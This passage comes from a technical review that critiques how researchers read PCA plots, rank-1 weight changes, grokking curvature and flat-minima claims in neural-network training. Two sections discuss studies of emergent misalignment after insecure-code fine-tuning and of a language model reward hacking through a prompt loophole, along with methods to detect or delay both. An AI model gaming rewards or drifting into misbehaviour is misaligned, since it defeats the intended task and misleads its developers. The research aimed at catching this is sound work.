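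Smoothness does not explain why different networks would bend the same way. If 100 networks wandered at random between the same two points, each would leave the straight line in different directions, and the best single direction would capture only about 0.6% of their combined spread away from the line. Mao and colleagues took the two intermediate points from averages over models at similar stages of training. Independent detours would mostly have cancelled in those averages, but the averages reproduced the picture, first for three configurations of one architecture and then for a much larger set of models. This is evidence of a shared route, although some of the bend could come from the way InPCA measures distance.

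The shared route may reflect the data. Mao and colleagues presume that networks learn easy images early and the hardest ones late. Either way, the result is about predictions, and two networks can make the same predictions with unrelated weights, so it is not evidence that either network's weights moved in only a few dimensions.

### Rank-1 changes to weight matrices

Recent work on reinforcement learning for language models uses "rank-1" in two senses. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, apply it to the change in each weight matrix between the base model and the trained one, ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this change as a sum,

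ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which every term has rank 1 and the sizes σ decrease. Cai and colleagues kept only the first term for each matrix, enlarged it to the size of the whole change and added it to the base model. On average, the result had 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests.

The abstract describes keeping 99.17% of the final accuracy as recovering over 99% of the performance gains. This slightly overstates the result, because the base model could already solve some of the problems. In one run on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the checkpoint after 5% of training already had 66% of the final score. Measured from that checkpoint, keeping 99.17% of the final accuracy means keeping about 98% of the improvement.

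This is good evidence about which part of the change matters for accuracy, but the change itself is not close to rank 1. Under DAPO, one of the reinforcement learning algorithms, the first term had only 19.3% of the length of ΔW. That is about 4% of the squared length, well above the 0.1% expected from noise. Scaling the term up to the full length of ΔW therefore multiplied it by about five, and performance peaked at around 0.7 of that length. Training had moved the weights much less in this direction and much more in others. Several of the other leading terms also improved reasoning substantially when used alone, so the first term is the most effective direction but not the only useful one.

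Cai and colleagues repeated the test on models trained in other ways. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rank-1 version kept 100% of the trained model's accuracy after DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, but only 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. They conclude that the rank-1 property is distinctive of reinforcement learning.

But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rank from the effect of size. The average change from fine-tuning was about 1,000 times larger than the change from DAPO, and the rescaling made the first term of the fine-tuning change another 13 times larger. The same base model solved 62% of these problems after only 5% of the DAPO run, so it is very unlikely to have started near 2.5%. The enlarged term probably damaged the model, and a test without the rescaling would be needed to tell whether low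 rank caused the low score.

Cai and colleagues also used early checkpoints to forecast the final rank-1 change. The table gives average scores on six reasoning tests for Qwen3-8B under three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Score after 40% of training | Forecast from those checkpoints | Score after the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 |

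The forecasts closed 99%, 66% and 47% of the remaining gap. A pure random walk can't be forecast this way, so these gains are evidence of a direction that persisted and improved the model. However, the method uses some information about the finished model, because it extrapolates until the predicted accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six tests, equals the finished model's accuracy.

The paper's other evidence of predictability is much weaker. A linear fit between the direction u₁ and accuracy had an average R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.914. The fitting method, partial least squares, uses the accuracies to choose the combination of coordinates that predicts them. If X holds the centred coordinates of u₁ at each checkpoint and y holds the centred accuracies, the predictor is proportional to XXᵀy. When X is pure noise with thousands of columns and far fewer rows, XXᵀ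 acts on y almost like multiplication by a constant. The predictor is then nearly proportional to y, and R² is close to 1 even though the coordinates are unrelated to accuracy.

### Rank-1 trajectories

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" to describe how weights move during training. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems for 500 steps and saved every step. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from every checkpoint's, flattened each difference into a vector and applied SVD to the whole sequence, which is PCA without centring. The leading direction can have any rank when reshaped into a matrix, so a rank-1 trajectory does not imply rank-1 changes to the weight matrix, and the converse does not hold either.

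In the smallest model, the coefficient along the leading direction grew almost linearly with the training step (R² above 0.98 for most matrices). Wei and colleagues conclude that the trajectories are "extremely low-rank and highly predictable".

A pure random walk gives similar numbers. Neither reinforcement learning paper makes this comparison, and the random-walk figures that follow are a new calculation, not theirs. Without centring, PCA works directly on the inner products min(s, t). For a long walk, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the eigenvectors satisfy

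∫₀¹ min(s, t) u(t) dt = λu(s).

Differentiating twice gives λu″ = −u, with u(0) = 0 and u′(1) = 0. The solutions are sin((k − ½)πt) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and their eigenvalues are 1/((k − ½)²π²). The eigenvalues add up to ½, so the first component accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the total squared displacement. Its coefficient follows sin(πt/2), the first quarter of a sine wave, and a straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96.

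The table compares a random walk with the results for the smallest model. The last four rows cover forecasts. To make them, Wei and colleagues found the leading direction from the first 75 steps, fitted a line to its coefficient and extended the line.

| Measurement | Language model | Pure random walk |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of the top five (one matrix) | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| R² of the straight line | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
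| Cosine between forecast and true change, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cosine between forecast and true change, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of forecast change relative to true change, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Length of forecast change relative to true change, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

The timing is also similar to that of a random walk. When Wei and colleagues computed the leading direction from all 500 steps, it matched the true change best near step 400. In a random walk of that length, the best match comes at about step 370.

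The model's R² is slightly higher than the random walk's, which suggests some drift. A drift only 3% as large as the noise in each step would raise R² to 0.98 over 500 steps. So neither the large first component nor the straight line is evidence that reinforcement learning follows an unusually simple path.

The accuracy results are evidence of structure. Replacing each checkpoint with its rank-1 reconstruction preserved nearly all the improvement on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The table of MATH accuracies shows that the forecasts also worked, using the first 15% of the run for the two smaller models and the first 20% for the largest.

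| Model | Base model | Forecast | Full run | Line through two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 87.2% |

Wei and colleagues do not list the accuracy of the last observed checkpoint, which would be the natural baseline. The nearest figures are their forecasts for step 100, which scored 67.8% and 79.6% for the two smaller models. Extending those forecasts to step 500 added 3.8 and 6.0 points, out of total gains of 23.4 and 21.6 points. Most of the improvement had come early, but the early direction kept helping well beyond the steps used to find it, which a random direction would probably not do.

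SVD contributes little to this success. The last column of the table shows results from an existing method that draws a straight line through two checkpoints in the full parameter space, and they are within 0.2 to 2.8 points of the rank-1 forecast. The forecasts need a direction that keeps improving the model, but they don't need the rest of the movement to be small.

Long forecasts show that the direction does not persist indefinitely. In the paper's results, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, although the abstract reports "continued improvement" when the method observes 50 steps and extrapolates to step 1,000. The largest model fell to 22.7%, below the base model's 73.9%. For Qwen3-4B, adding observations made the forecast for step 1,000 worse, from 78.3% with 50 steps to 50.9% with 125. If the run had followed a single straight line, more observations should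 have improved the forecast.

### Curvature outside the path in grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly succeeds on new ones. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) studied this by training small networks, built like language models and with about 290,000 parameters, on modular arithmetic. PC1 explained 68–83% of the variance in the paths of their attention matrices, the weights that control how the network combines its inputs. Xu concludes that training followed an essentially one-dimensional path, and that the loss curved in directions outside that path.

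Xu found that PC1's share of the variance was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher in training runs than in random walks. This shows that the runs were not pure random walks, but counting in standard deviations exaggerates the difference. PC1's share varies so little between high-dimensional random walks that a modest excess over their usual 61% amounts to many standard deviations.

Some of the excess may also come from weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, rather than from learning the task. By step 2,900, when the networks learning addition typically grokked, weight decay would have removed about 94% of the initial weights' contribution. That movement follows a straight line towards zero, so it adds to PC1 in every run with this setting.

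To probe the curvature, Xu took one gradient step on each of two batches of examples, then repeated the two steps in the opposite order. If the gradient were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference. To leading order, the gap between the two results is

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian for batches A and B. Xu calls this gap the commutator. In all 36 conditions, the part of it perpendicular to the PCA subspace had about 1.000 of its total length. Xu takes this as evidence that curvature does not push the path out of the subspace.

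Almost any vector would pass this test. In 290,000 dimensions, a random vector has only about √(24/290,000), or 0.9%, of its length in a given 24-dimensional subspace, so the part perpendicular to the subspace has 0.99996 of the total length. Xu therefore compares the PCA subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension. The PCA subspace captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the commutator as the random subspaces did.

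The commutators were therefore less perpendicular to the PCA subspace than chance would make them. Xu nevertheless presents the ratio as confirmation of "genuine geometric orthogonality". It actually shows that curvature had a small but real component along the directions in which the weights had moved. (The PCA directions involve only the attention matrices, whereas the random subspaces cover all the weights. That mismatch could account for a factor of about 1.5 at most if the commutators had no preferred direction within those matrices.)

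The claim that the path "actively avoids" high-curvature directions is also weakly supported. In the main analysis, the cosine between training steps and commutators was indistinguishable from the cosine for random vectors, which indicates no relation rather than avoidance. In a separate comparison of learning rates, the cosine was 0.18 to 0.86 times the random level at the lowest rate and 1.4 to 1.8 times at the highest. The path may therefore avoid these directions at low learning rates, but it does not do so in general across these runs.

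Xu's interventions provide stronger evidence, though partly for a different conclusion. After step 500, Xu left the gradient unchanged in 16 PCA directions and weakened it in all others. Removing 75% of the gradient outside the 16 directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. The 16 directions explained most of the path's variance, so this is direct evidence that a good PCA summary of a run need not be a subspace in which the network can learn.

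Xu also infers that grokking requires movement along the PCA directions. The experiment cannot show this, because it never removed that movement. The control with random directions doesn't show it either. Weakening the gradient outside 16 random directions had little effect, but grokking failed there too when Xu removed that part of the gradient completely. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so partial weakening shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, rescales the steps and so cancels most of that change. A fairer control would use 16 directions that contain as much of the gradient as the PCA directions do.

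## Reading turning points as stages of learning

When a network groks, its score on new examples shows when the change happened. Often researchers don't know which score to watch, so they look for signs of change in the shape of the path. In a plot of PC1 against PC2, the obvious sign is a bend. If the path changes direction at step 50,000, researchers may be tempted to conclude that the network finished learning one thing then and began learning another.

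### A bend with no event behind it

The two cosine waves of a random walk also produce a bend, halfway through. If s goes from 0 to π over the course of the walk, its coordinates on PC1 and PC2 are proportional to cos s and ½ cos 2s, and the slope of the drawn path is

sin 2s / sin s = 2 cos s.

The slope goes from 2 at one end to −2 at the other, so the path turns by 127° in total. Half of that turning happens in the middle fifth of the walk, so the plot shows two fairly straight stretches with a quick turn between them. A phase change (an abrupt switch from one kind of behaviour to another) might look the same. In the full space, though, the walk turns no differently in the middle than elsewhere.

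PC2 can also look like a temporary behaviour, because it moves away from its starting value and then comes back. *The purposeful drunkard* reports that this reading has been applied to the activity inside a network, plotted layer by layer. One behaviour was interpreted as developing steadily with depth, and another as peaking in the middle layers and returning to its baseline, but a random walk produces both curves.

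### Transformers that approach ridge regression and then leave it

Carroll and colleagues studied a bend they could check against other evidence. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on small regression problems. Each problem has a hidden list of eight numbers, t, called the task. The network reads pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise. At each of 16 positions, it must predict y from the current x and the earlier pairs. This is in-context learning, because the network works out the task from its input while its weights stay fixed.

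One good method is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the earlier x's, Y holds their y's and σ² is the variance of the noise. It works for new tasks as well as old ones. If training uses only M different tasks, the network can do better on those by memorizing them. It then averages the M stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs well. This memorizing solution has the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, but it does worse than ridge regression on new ones.

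Carroll and colleagues drew one list of random tasks and trained each network on the first M of them, with M between 1 and 32,768. Another network got a new task every time. All 24 networks had 2.65 million parameters, the same initial weights, the same learning-rate schedule and the same 2,203 checkpoints over 150,000 steps. The lists are nested, so every network's training data includes the first task, and the networks can be compared fairly on it.

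They described each checkpoint in function space, by its outputs instead of its weights. The outputs were 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences from the shared first task, or 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then applied PCA to the checkpoints of all the runs together, which projects every run onto the same plane. A single run therefore has much less influence on which way its own path seems to bend.

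The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. For 24 independent high-dimensional random walks from a common start, they would explain only about 7%, because each walk would move in its own direction. For a single random walk, they would explain 76%. The networks therefore moved in shared directions, which is partly expected because all of them were learning the first task. But the plot omits 72.5% of the variance, so a path that passes close to a point in the plot may still be far from it in function space.

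To interpret the plane, Carroll and colleagues calculated the exact predictions of ridge regression and of each memorizing solution on the same 512 sequences, and projected them onto the plane. They did this after the PCA, so these reference points did not affect the choice of plane. PC2 still matched the difference between ridge regression and memorizing.

Networks with few training tasks went straight to the memorizing solution. As the number of tasks increased, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning to the memorizing solution. With 362 or more tasks, the networks went to ridge regression and stayed there.

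Carroll and colleagues warn that, because of Lissajous curves, turning points like these are "not necessarily caused by meaningful signals in the data". They trust the bend only because it agrees with the networks' error on new tasks (the out-of-distribution loss). For networks with 16 to 128 tasks, this error fell towards that of ridge regression, reached its minimum at about the time PC2 turned, and then rose again.

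This is a good check because ridge regression and memorizing make different predictions on new tasks. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a study of how language models acquire in-context learning, recommends tests with this property. Different ways of using the context often give the same answer, so accuracy on ordinary questions can't show which one a model uses.

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Solution at the end of training |
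|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

Comparing runs rules out some explanations that a single run would leave open. The turn came almost six times later with 128 tasks than with 16, although both runs had the same checkpoints and learning-rate schedule. The learning rate was still rising steadily at both times, so the turn does not reflect a sudden change in step size. However, the lowest error is a sign of a transition only if the error clearly rises afterwards. With 512 tasks, the error was lowest at step 34,400, but that network stayed at ridge regression.

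The curves still depend on how the checkpoints are spaced. The full set combined logarithmically and evenly spaced checkpoints. The logarithmically spaced ones alone gave much the same picture, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that evenly spaced ones bring out other patterns of variation. The number of test sequences mattered much less, and 16 sequences gave a picture similar to that from 512.

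Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance from the reference solutions using all the outputs, so the measurement included the missing 72.5%. They found that PC2 depended most on the third to fifth predictions in each sequence, an early stretch where ridge regression and memorizing differ strongly. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly. Together with the error on new tasks, these results are strong evidence that the detour was real.

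Panwar and colleagues had already found the detour by measuring error on new tasks. PCA also showed that the networks' predictions on a training task take the same detour, and that it grows gradually with the number of tasks. But Carroll and colleagues could identify the bend only because they had formulas for both solutions, and nobody has such formulas for what a language model learns. Similar outputs also don't prove that a network carries out ridge regression internally, and Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether the match extends to all inputs. They explain the detour as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and they measure complexity with the local learning coefficient.

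### PC1 as a clock of development

Some bends that resemble Lissajous curves may reflect real stages of learning. A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* argues that if a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to be a "developmental clock" that tracks progress instead of the number of steps. The turning point of PC2 then tends to mark the midpoint of development, even if that comes early or late in the run. Carroll and colleagues similarly interpret PC1 as development time, because it closely followed each network's loss on the shared task.

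A simple two-stage run shows how this could work. Suppose a network moves a distance of 1 in one direction and then the same distance at right angles to it, at a steady speed within each stage. If both stages have the same number of checkpoints, PC1 points from the start of the path to its end and explains 80% of the variance, and PC2 explains the other 20%. The PC1 coordinate rises throughout, while the PC2 coordinate falls until the corner and then rises. If the first stage instead takes only a fifth of the run, the shares hardly change (79% and 21%), and the PC2 coordinate still turns exactly at the corner, now after 20% of the steps.

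Here the bend marks a real event at the correct time. But PC1 explains about four times as much variance as PC2, as it would in a long random walk, so this ratio doesn't prove that an event occurred. An early bend doesn't prove it either, because a random walk whose steps shrink fast enough can also turn after 20% of the run.

The commenter reports seeing the clock effect in a few systems, and conjectures that if a run has phase transitions, PCA will tend to use the Lissajous curves as coordinates for locating them. PC2 splits the range of PC1 in half, and later components split it further. The commenter got some way towards proving the conjecture before moving on to other work, and advises readers to "take the story with a grain of salt". They also say there is no general link between the midpoint and a phase transition. So even if the conjecture is true, a bend is only a reason to test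 the model's behaviour around that time.

### How one study came to rely less on turning points

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used turning points as supporting evidence for stages of training. They studied a language model with about three million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000. They used plateaus in the local learning coefficient to locate the boundaries between stages, then applied PCA to the models' outputs and looked for turning points near those boundaries.

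The researchers plotted every pair of the top three components and looked for moments when all three plots had a sharp corner or a vertex, which is a point where a curve follows a circle unusually closely. They called such a moment a form. The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to stage boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000.

The explained variance does not rule out a random walk. The language model's first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, compared with 61%, 15% and 7% for a long random walk. Hoogland and colleagues call Lissajous curves the null hypothesis and say that a turning point is not enough to establish an important event. They also warn against the opposite error of dismissing the curves as a random walk. When they plotted the model's components against time alongside those of a simulated random walk, many resembled the random walk's waves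 only during certain stages.

Requiring all three plots to agree excludes the bend that a pure random walk makes at its halfway point. That bend is a vertex in the plots of PC1 against PC2 and PC2 against PC3, but not in PC1 against PC3, where the curve is momentarily straight.

However, the exact requirement is so strict that it would exclude almost everything else too. Let h be the difference between one coordinate of the path and the same coordinate of the circle's centre. If all three plots meet the condition with matching centres, the study's own equations imply, for each coordinate separately,

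hh′ = 0 and h′² + hh″ = 0,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to time. If h is not zero, the first equation gives h′ = 0. If h is zero, the second equation gives h′ = 0. Every coordinate must therefore stand still at once, so a path that keeps moving in these three dimensions has no exact forms.

The reported forms can therefore only be approximate. Hoogland and colleagues tested the first equation and found good agreement. In the regression model, for instance, a coordinate and the corresponding centre were both 45. But that coordinate was still changing, so the second equation fails there. They also smoothed the curves before looking for vertices, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same procedure would find approximate forms in a smoothed random walk.

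Too few checkpoints can make a bend look sharper than it is. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found a turning point that appeared as a sharp corner in PCA plots of transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Hoogland and colleagues saved more checkpoints of their own model and found a rounded turn.

Direct tests of the language model are better evidence for its stages than the forms are. Around step 900, at the end of the first stage, its predictions most closely matched simple statistics of which word fragment follows which. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, it developed induction heads, internal components that detect an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and help predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Over the same period, its predictions improved late in a text relative to early in it.

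When Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) revised the study as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they dropped the forms from the main text and identified the stages using the local learning coefficient alone. They also cited Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying training with tools such as PCA. The new method still depends on the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing, but they found the first four language-model stages in all five runs with different random seeds. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), replaces "Drives" with "and" in the title and describes the evidence for the link between degeneracy and development as "suggestive".

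The revised study does use a random walk as a baseline in another analysis, which covers the list of numbers the language model has for each position in a text. PCA of these lists also produced Lissajous curves, but by step 6,400 PC1 explained 94.2% of the variance, compared with the 61% expected of a random walk. Hoogland and colleagues concluded that the positions lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one.

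### When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

The timing of a change matters more when the change makes a model unsafe. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. If the misbehavior starts at a recognizable point, developers could stop training before then.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looks for that point with behavioural tests. The researchers fine-tuned several large language models to write insecure code for 40 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and tested each checkpoint for coding-task performance and alignment. On average, 93% of the task learning came before any emergent misalignment. In five of the seven combinations of model and random seed that became misaligned, training could be stopped before this happened while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Fine-tuning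 on medical data gave a similar pattern.

The last safe step was 8 in two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, 24 in a run of Qwen3-235B and 36 in a run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The exact steps are uncertain because these are all multiples of four, which does not fit the stated spacing of five. A random walk with the same checkpoints would bend shortly after step 20. In the Qwen run, someone could easily have mistaken such a bend for the onset of misalignment, but in the other three runs it would have been at least 12 steps from the last safe step.

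The behavioural tests measure the misbehaviour directly, so they don't depend on interpreting a curve. But the checkpoint spacing still limits how precisely they can time a change. An interval of five steps is an eighth of the whole run, and a change that seems to happen within it could have been sudden or gradual.

### Reward hacking and the direction of updates

A change of direction might also warn of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that this happens when training drifts away from a stable, low-dimensional path. They describe their study as preliminary.

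In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training and found its leading singular direction on the output side. They then calculated the cosine between this direction at step 20 and at step 80. In a run without reward hacking, the average cosine was around 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with reward hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the cosine fell below 0.1 in a few individual layers. Using the five leading directions instead of one gave a similar gap.

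Both runs had directions that persisted, since a random walk does not explain the averages in either. If the change to a large weight matrix were pure noise, its leading direction would be almost completely different by step 80, and the cosine would be close to zero.

The difference between the runs is harder to interpret because Deng and colleagues compare one clean run with one hacking run and report no repeats with other random seeds. They measured many weight matrices, but all the matrices in a run share the same training history, so we can't tell from them how much the cosine varies between runs of the same kind.

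The hacking run may also have moved further after step 20. Suppose we treat each change as a single vector, and the movement between steps 20 and 80 is at right angles to the earlier movement. If the later movement is 0.75 times as long as the earlier one, the cosine between the total changes at steps 20 and 80 is 0.8. If it is 1.33 times as long, the cosine is 0.6. This difference in distance reproduces the gap in the averages even if both runs turned equally sharply. Comparing the runs at equal distances from the start would help separate the two explanations.

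The measurement also doesn't show that drift comes before hacking. Under ordinary training in this setting, the model's reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the comparison of steps 20 and 80 spans that whole period. The change of direction could have caused the hacking, or it could just be the effect on the weights of learning to use the loophole. Cosines between closely spaced checkpoints would show whether the direction changed first.

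Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. They trained briefly on clean examples, found the leading directions of the resulting weight changes, and projected every reinforcement-learning gradient onto one, five or ten of these directions. The table gives the true reward, measured with the loophole removed.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
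| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

This is stronger evidence than the cosines, because it shows that restricting the updates delays the hacking while the model still performs well on the real task. The delay was longest with one direction, when the model did not reach the high-reward hacking regime within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, it did not hack until about step 200.

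The experiment does not show that the clean directions themselves are responsible, because projecting onto any small set of directions removes most of the gradient and could slow the discovery of a loophole. Deng and colleagues do not compare their method with projection onto the same number of random directions. They do compare it with two other ways of stabilizing training, both of which ended with a true reward of zero after two epochs.

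## Claims about flat minima and safety basins

A plot of the loss around a trained network often shows a wide basin. Researchers may infer that the minimum is flat, and therefore that the network will do well on new data. For language models, they sometimes infer instead that a model in a wide basin will keep refusing harmful requests after someone changes its weights. Each inference can fail even if the plot is accurate.

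### Three measures of flatness

Flatness can refer to the average curvature, the highest curvature or the volume of the low-loss region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) discusses the highest curvature, the volume and the trace of the Hessian, which is the average curvature multiplied by the number of weights.

Researchers measure average sharpness by adding random noise to every weight and recording the average rise in loss. Near a minimum, this rise is about ½ρ² tr(H) for noise with standard deviation ρ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. For worst-case sharpness, they search for the change of length ρ that raises the loss most. That rise is about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. They measure volume as the size of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss rises by less than some amount ε.

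These measures can disagree even with two weights. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 1 and 1, and another has 1.99 and 0.01. The average is 1 for both. The second minimum is sharper if we measure by the highest curvature, which is almost twice as large there. But the low-loss region around each minimum is an ellipse with area 2πε/√(h₁h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures. This area is about seven times larger at the second minimum, so the second is flatter by that measure.

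A slice along random directions shows roughly the average curvature, so a wide basin in such a plot is evidence about the average only.

### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Researchers commonly give two reasons for expecting flat minima to generalize. The first is that the loss on new data may resemble a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only a little if the minimum is flat. The second is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded without raising the loss much, so they take fewer digits to specify, and models with simpler descriptions tend to overfit less.

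Dinh and colleagues object that the sharpness of a ReLU network can change while its outputs stay the same. The two-weight network used earlier to explain filter normalization shows how large the change can be. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is a solution. The loss stays at zero along this curve, so one eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0 and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂².

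| w₁ | w₂ | Output for input 3 | Highest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 100.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 | 1,000,000 |

All three settings give the same answers on new data, so the difference in curvature is irrelevant to generalization.

The volume measure fails in another way. At a given w₁, the loss stays below ε while w₂ is within √(2ε)/w₁ of 1/w₁. Adding up these widths over all positive w₁ gives 2√(2ε)∫dw₁/w₁, which is infinite. Every solution lies in this infinite region, so all of them are equally flat by this measure. Dinh and colleagues prove both results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

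The argument shows that raw sharpness can't explain generalization, but the two could still be correlated among the networks that people actually train, because ordinary training may never produce weights as lopsided as 1,000 and 0.001. The argument also doesn't apply to measures that correct for scale, such as adaptive sharpness. Adaptive sharpness changes each weight in proportion to its size, much as filter normalization does for whole filters, so it is the same for all three rows of the table.

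### Do corrected measures predict generalization?

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They ranked networks that shared an architecture and training data, once by sharpness and once by error on new data. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. It should be clearly positive if flatter networks generalize better.

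| Networks | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate and other settings | Little relation on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on unusual images, such as sketches |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | Correlation at most 0.04 |
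| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | As low as −0.68 |

The BERT result is especially informative because sharpness did not predict the models' error rates on one of the harder tests, even though those rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Among the ResNets, sharpness did track test error closely when the networks used the same augmentation settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that sharpness mostly reflects training settings such as the learning rate. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions. A high learning rate can help a ResNet trained from scratch, but its large steps can damage useful features that a fine-tuned CLIP model learned from a much bigger dataset. Flatter solutions can therefore generalize either better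 or worse.

They also studied a simple linear model in which the best measure is known. With a suitable correction for scale, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The sum predicts generalization well when most of the true coefficients are zero, but the largest value predicts it better when they are not. So the right definition of flatness depends on the data, and we usually don't understand the data well enough to choose a definition in advance.

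da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue instead that adaptive sharpness corrects for too little in transformers. Attention depends on the product of two matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. If the matrices have 64 columns, A has 4,096 free entries, and adaptive sharpness allows for only the 64 on its diagonal. da Silva and colleagues define a distance that ignores all of these equivalent changes, and report a stronger correlation with generalization than any they had seen before for large vision and language transformers. This is a good reason not to treat the 2023 results as final. But a strong correlation shows that a measure has predictive value, and the claim that flatter is better also requires the correlation to be positive across settings.

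Other evidence comes from relative flatness, a measure that is also unaffected by rescaling layers or neurons. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes its correlation with generalization as strong and extends work on flatness to convolutional networks, for which measures designed for fully connected layers take too much computation. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) studied grokking and found that relative flatness consistently predicted generalization. When they discouraged flat solutions during training, the networks generalized later. This intervention is stronger evidence than a ranking of finished models, but a delay doesn't prove that flatness is necessary, and Han and colleagues call it only "potentially necessary".

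In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found in large experiments that weight decay, data augmentation and even a training method designed to reduce sharpness often led to sharper minima. These sharper minima could coincide with better generalization and robustness. In small classification problems, a tighter boundary between classes increased sharpness even when the network generalized perfectly. They conclude that some functions need sharper minima than others.

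Theoretical results are also mixed. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves that flatness implies generalization for some two-layer ReLU networks, but that for others some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize. A corrected measure may therefore be useful within one well-studied family of networks. A basin in a plot is much weaker evidence, because it usually isn't one of these measures and the plot shows only one or two directions.

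### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to find stages of training, is not restricted to a plane. It measures how quickly the volume of the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. Close to the solution, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

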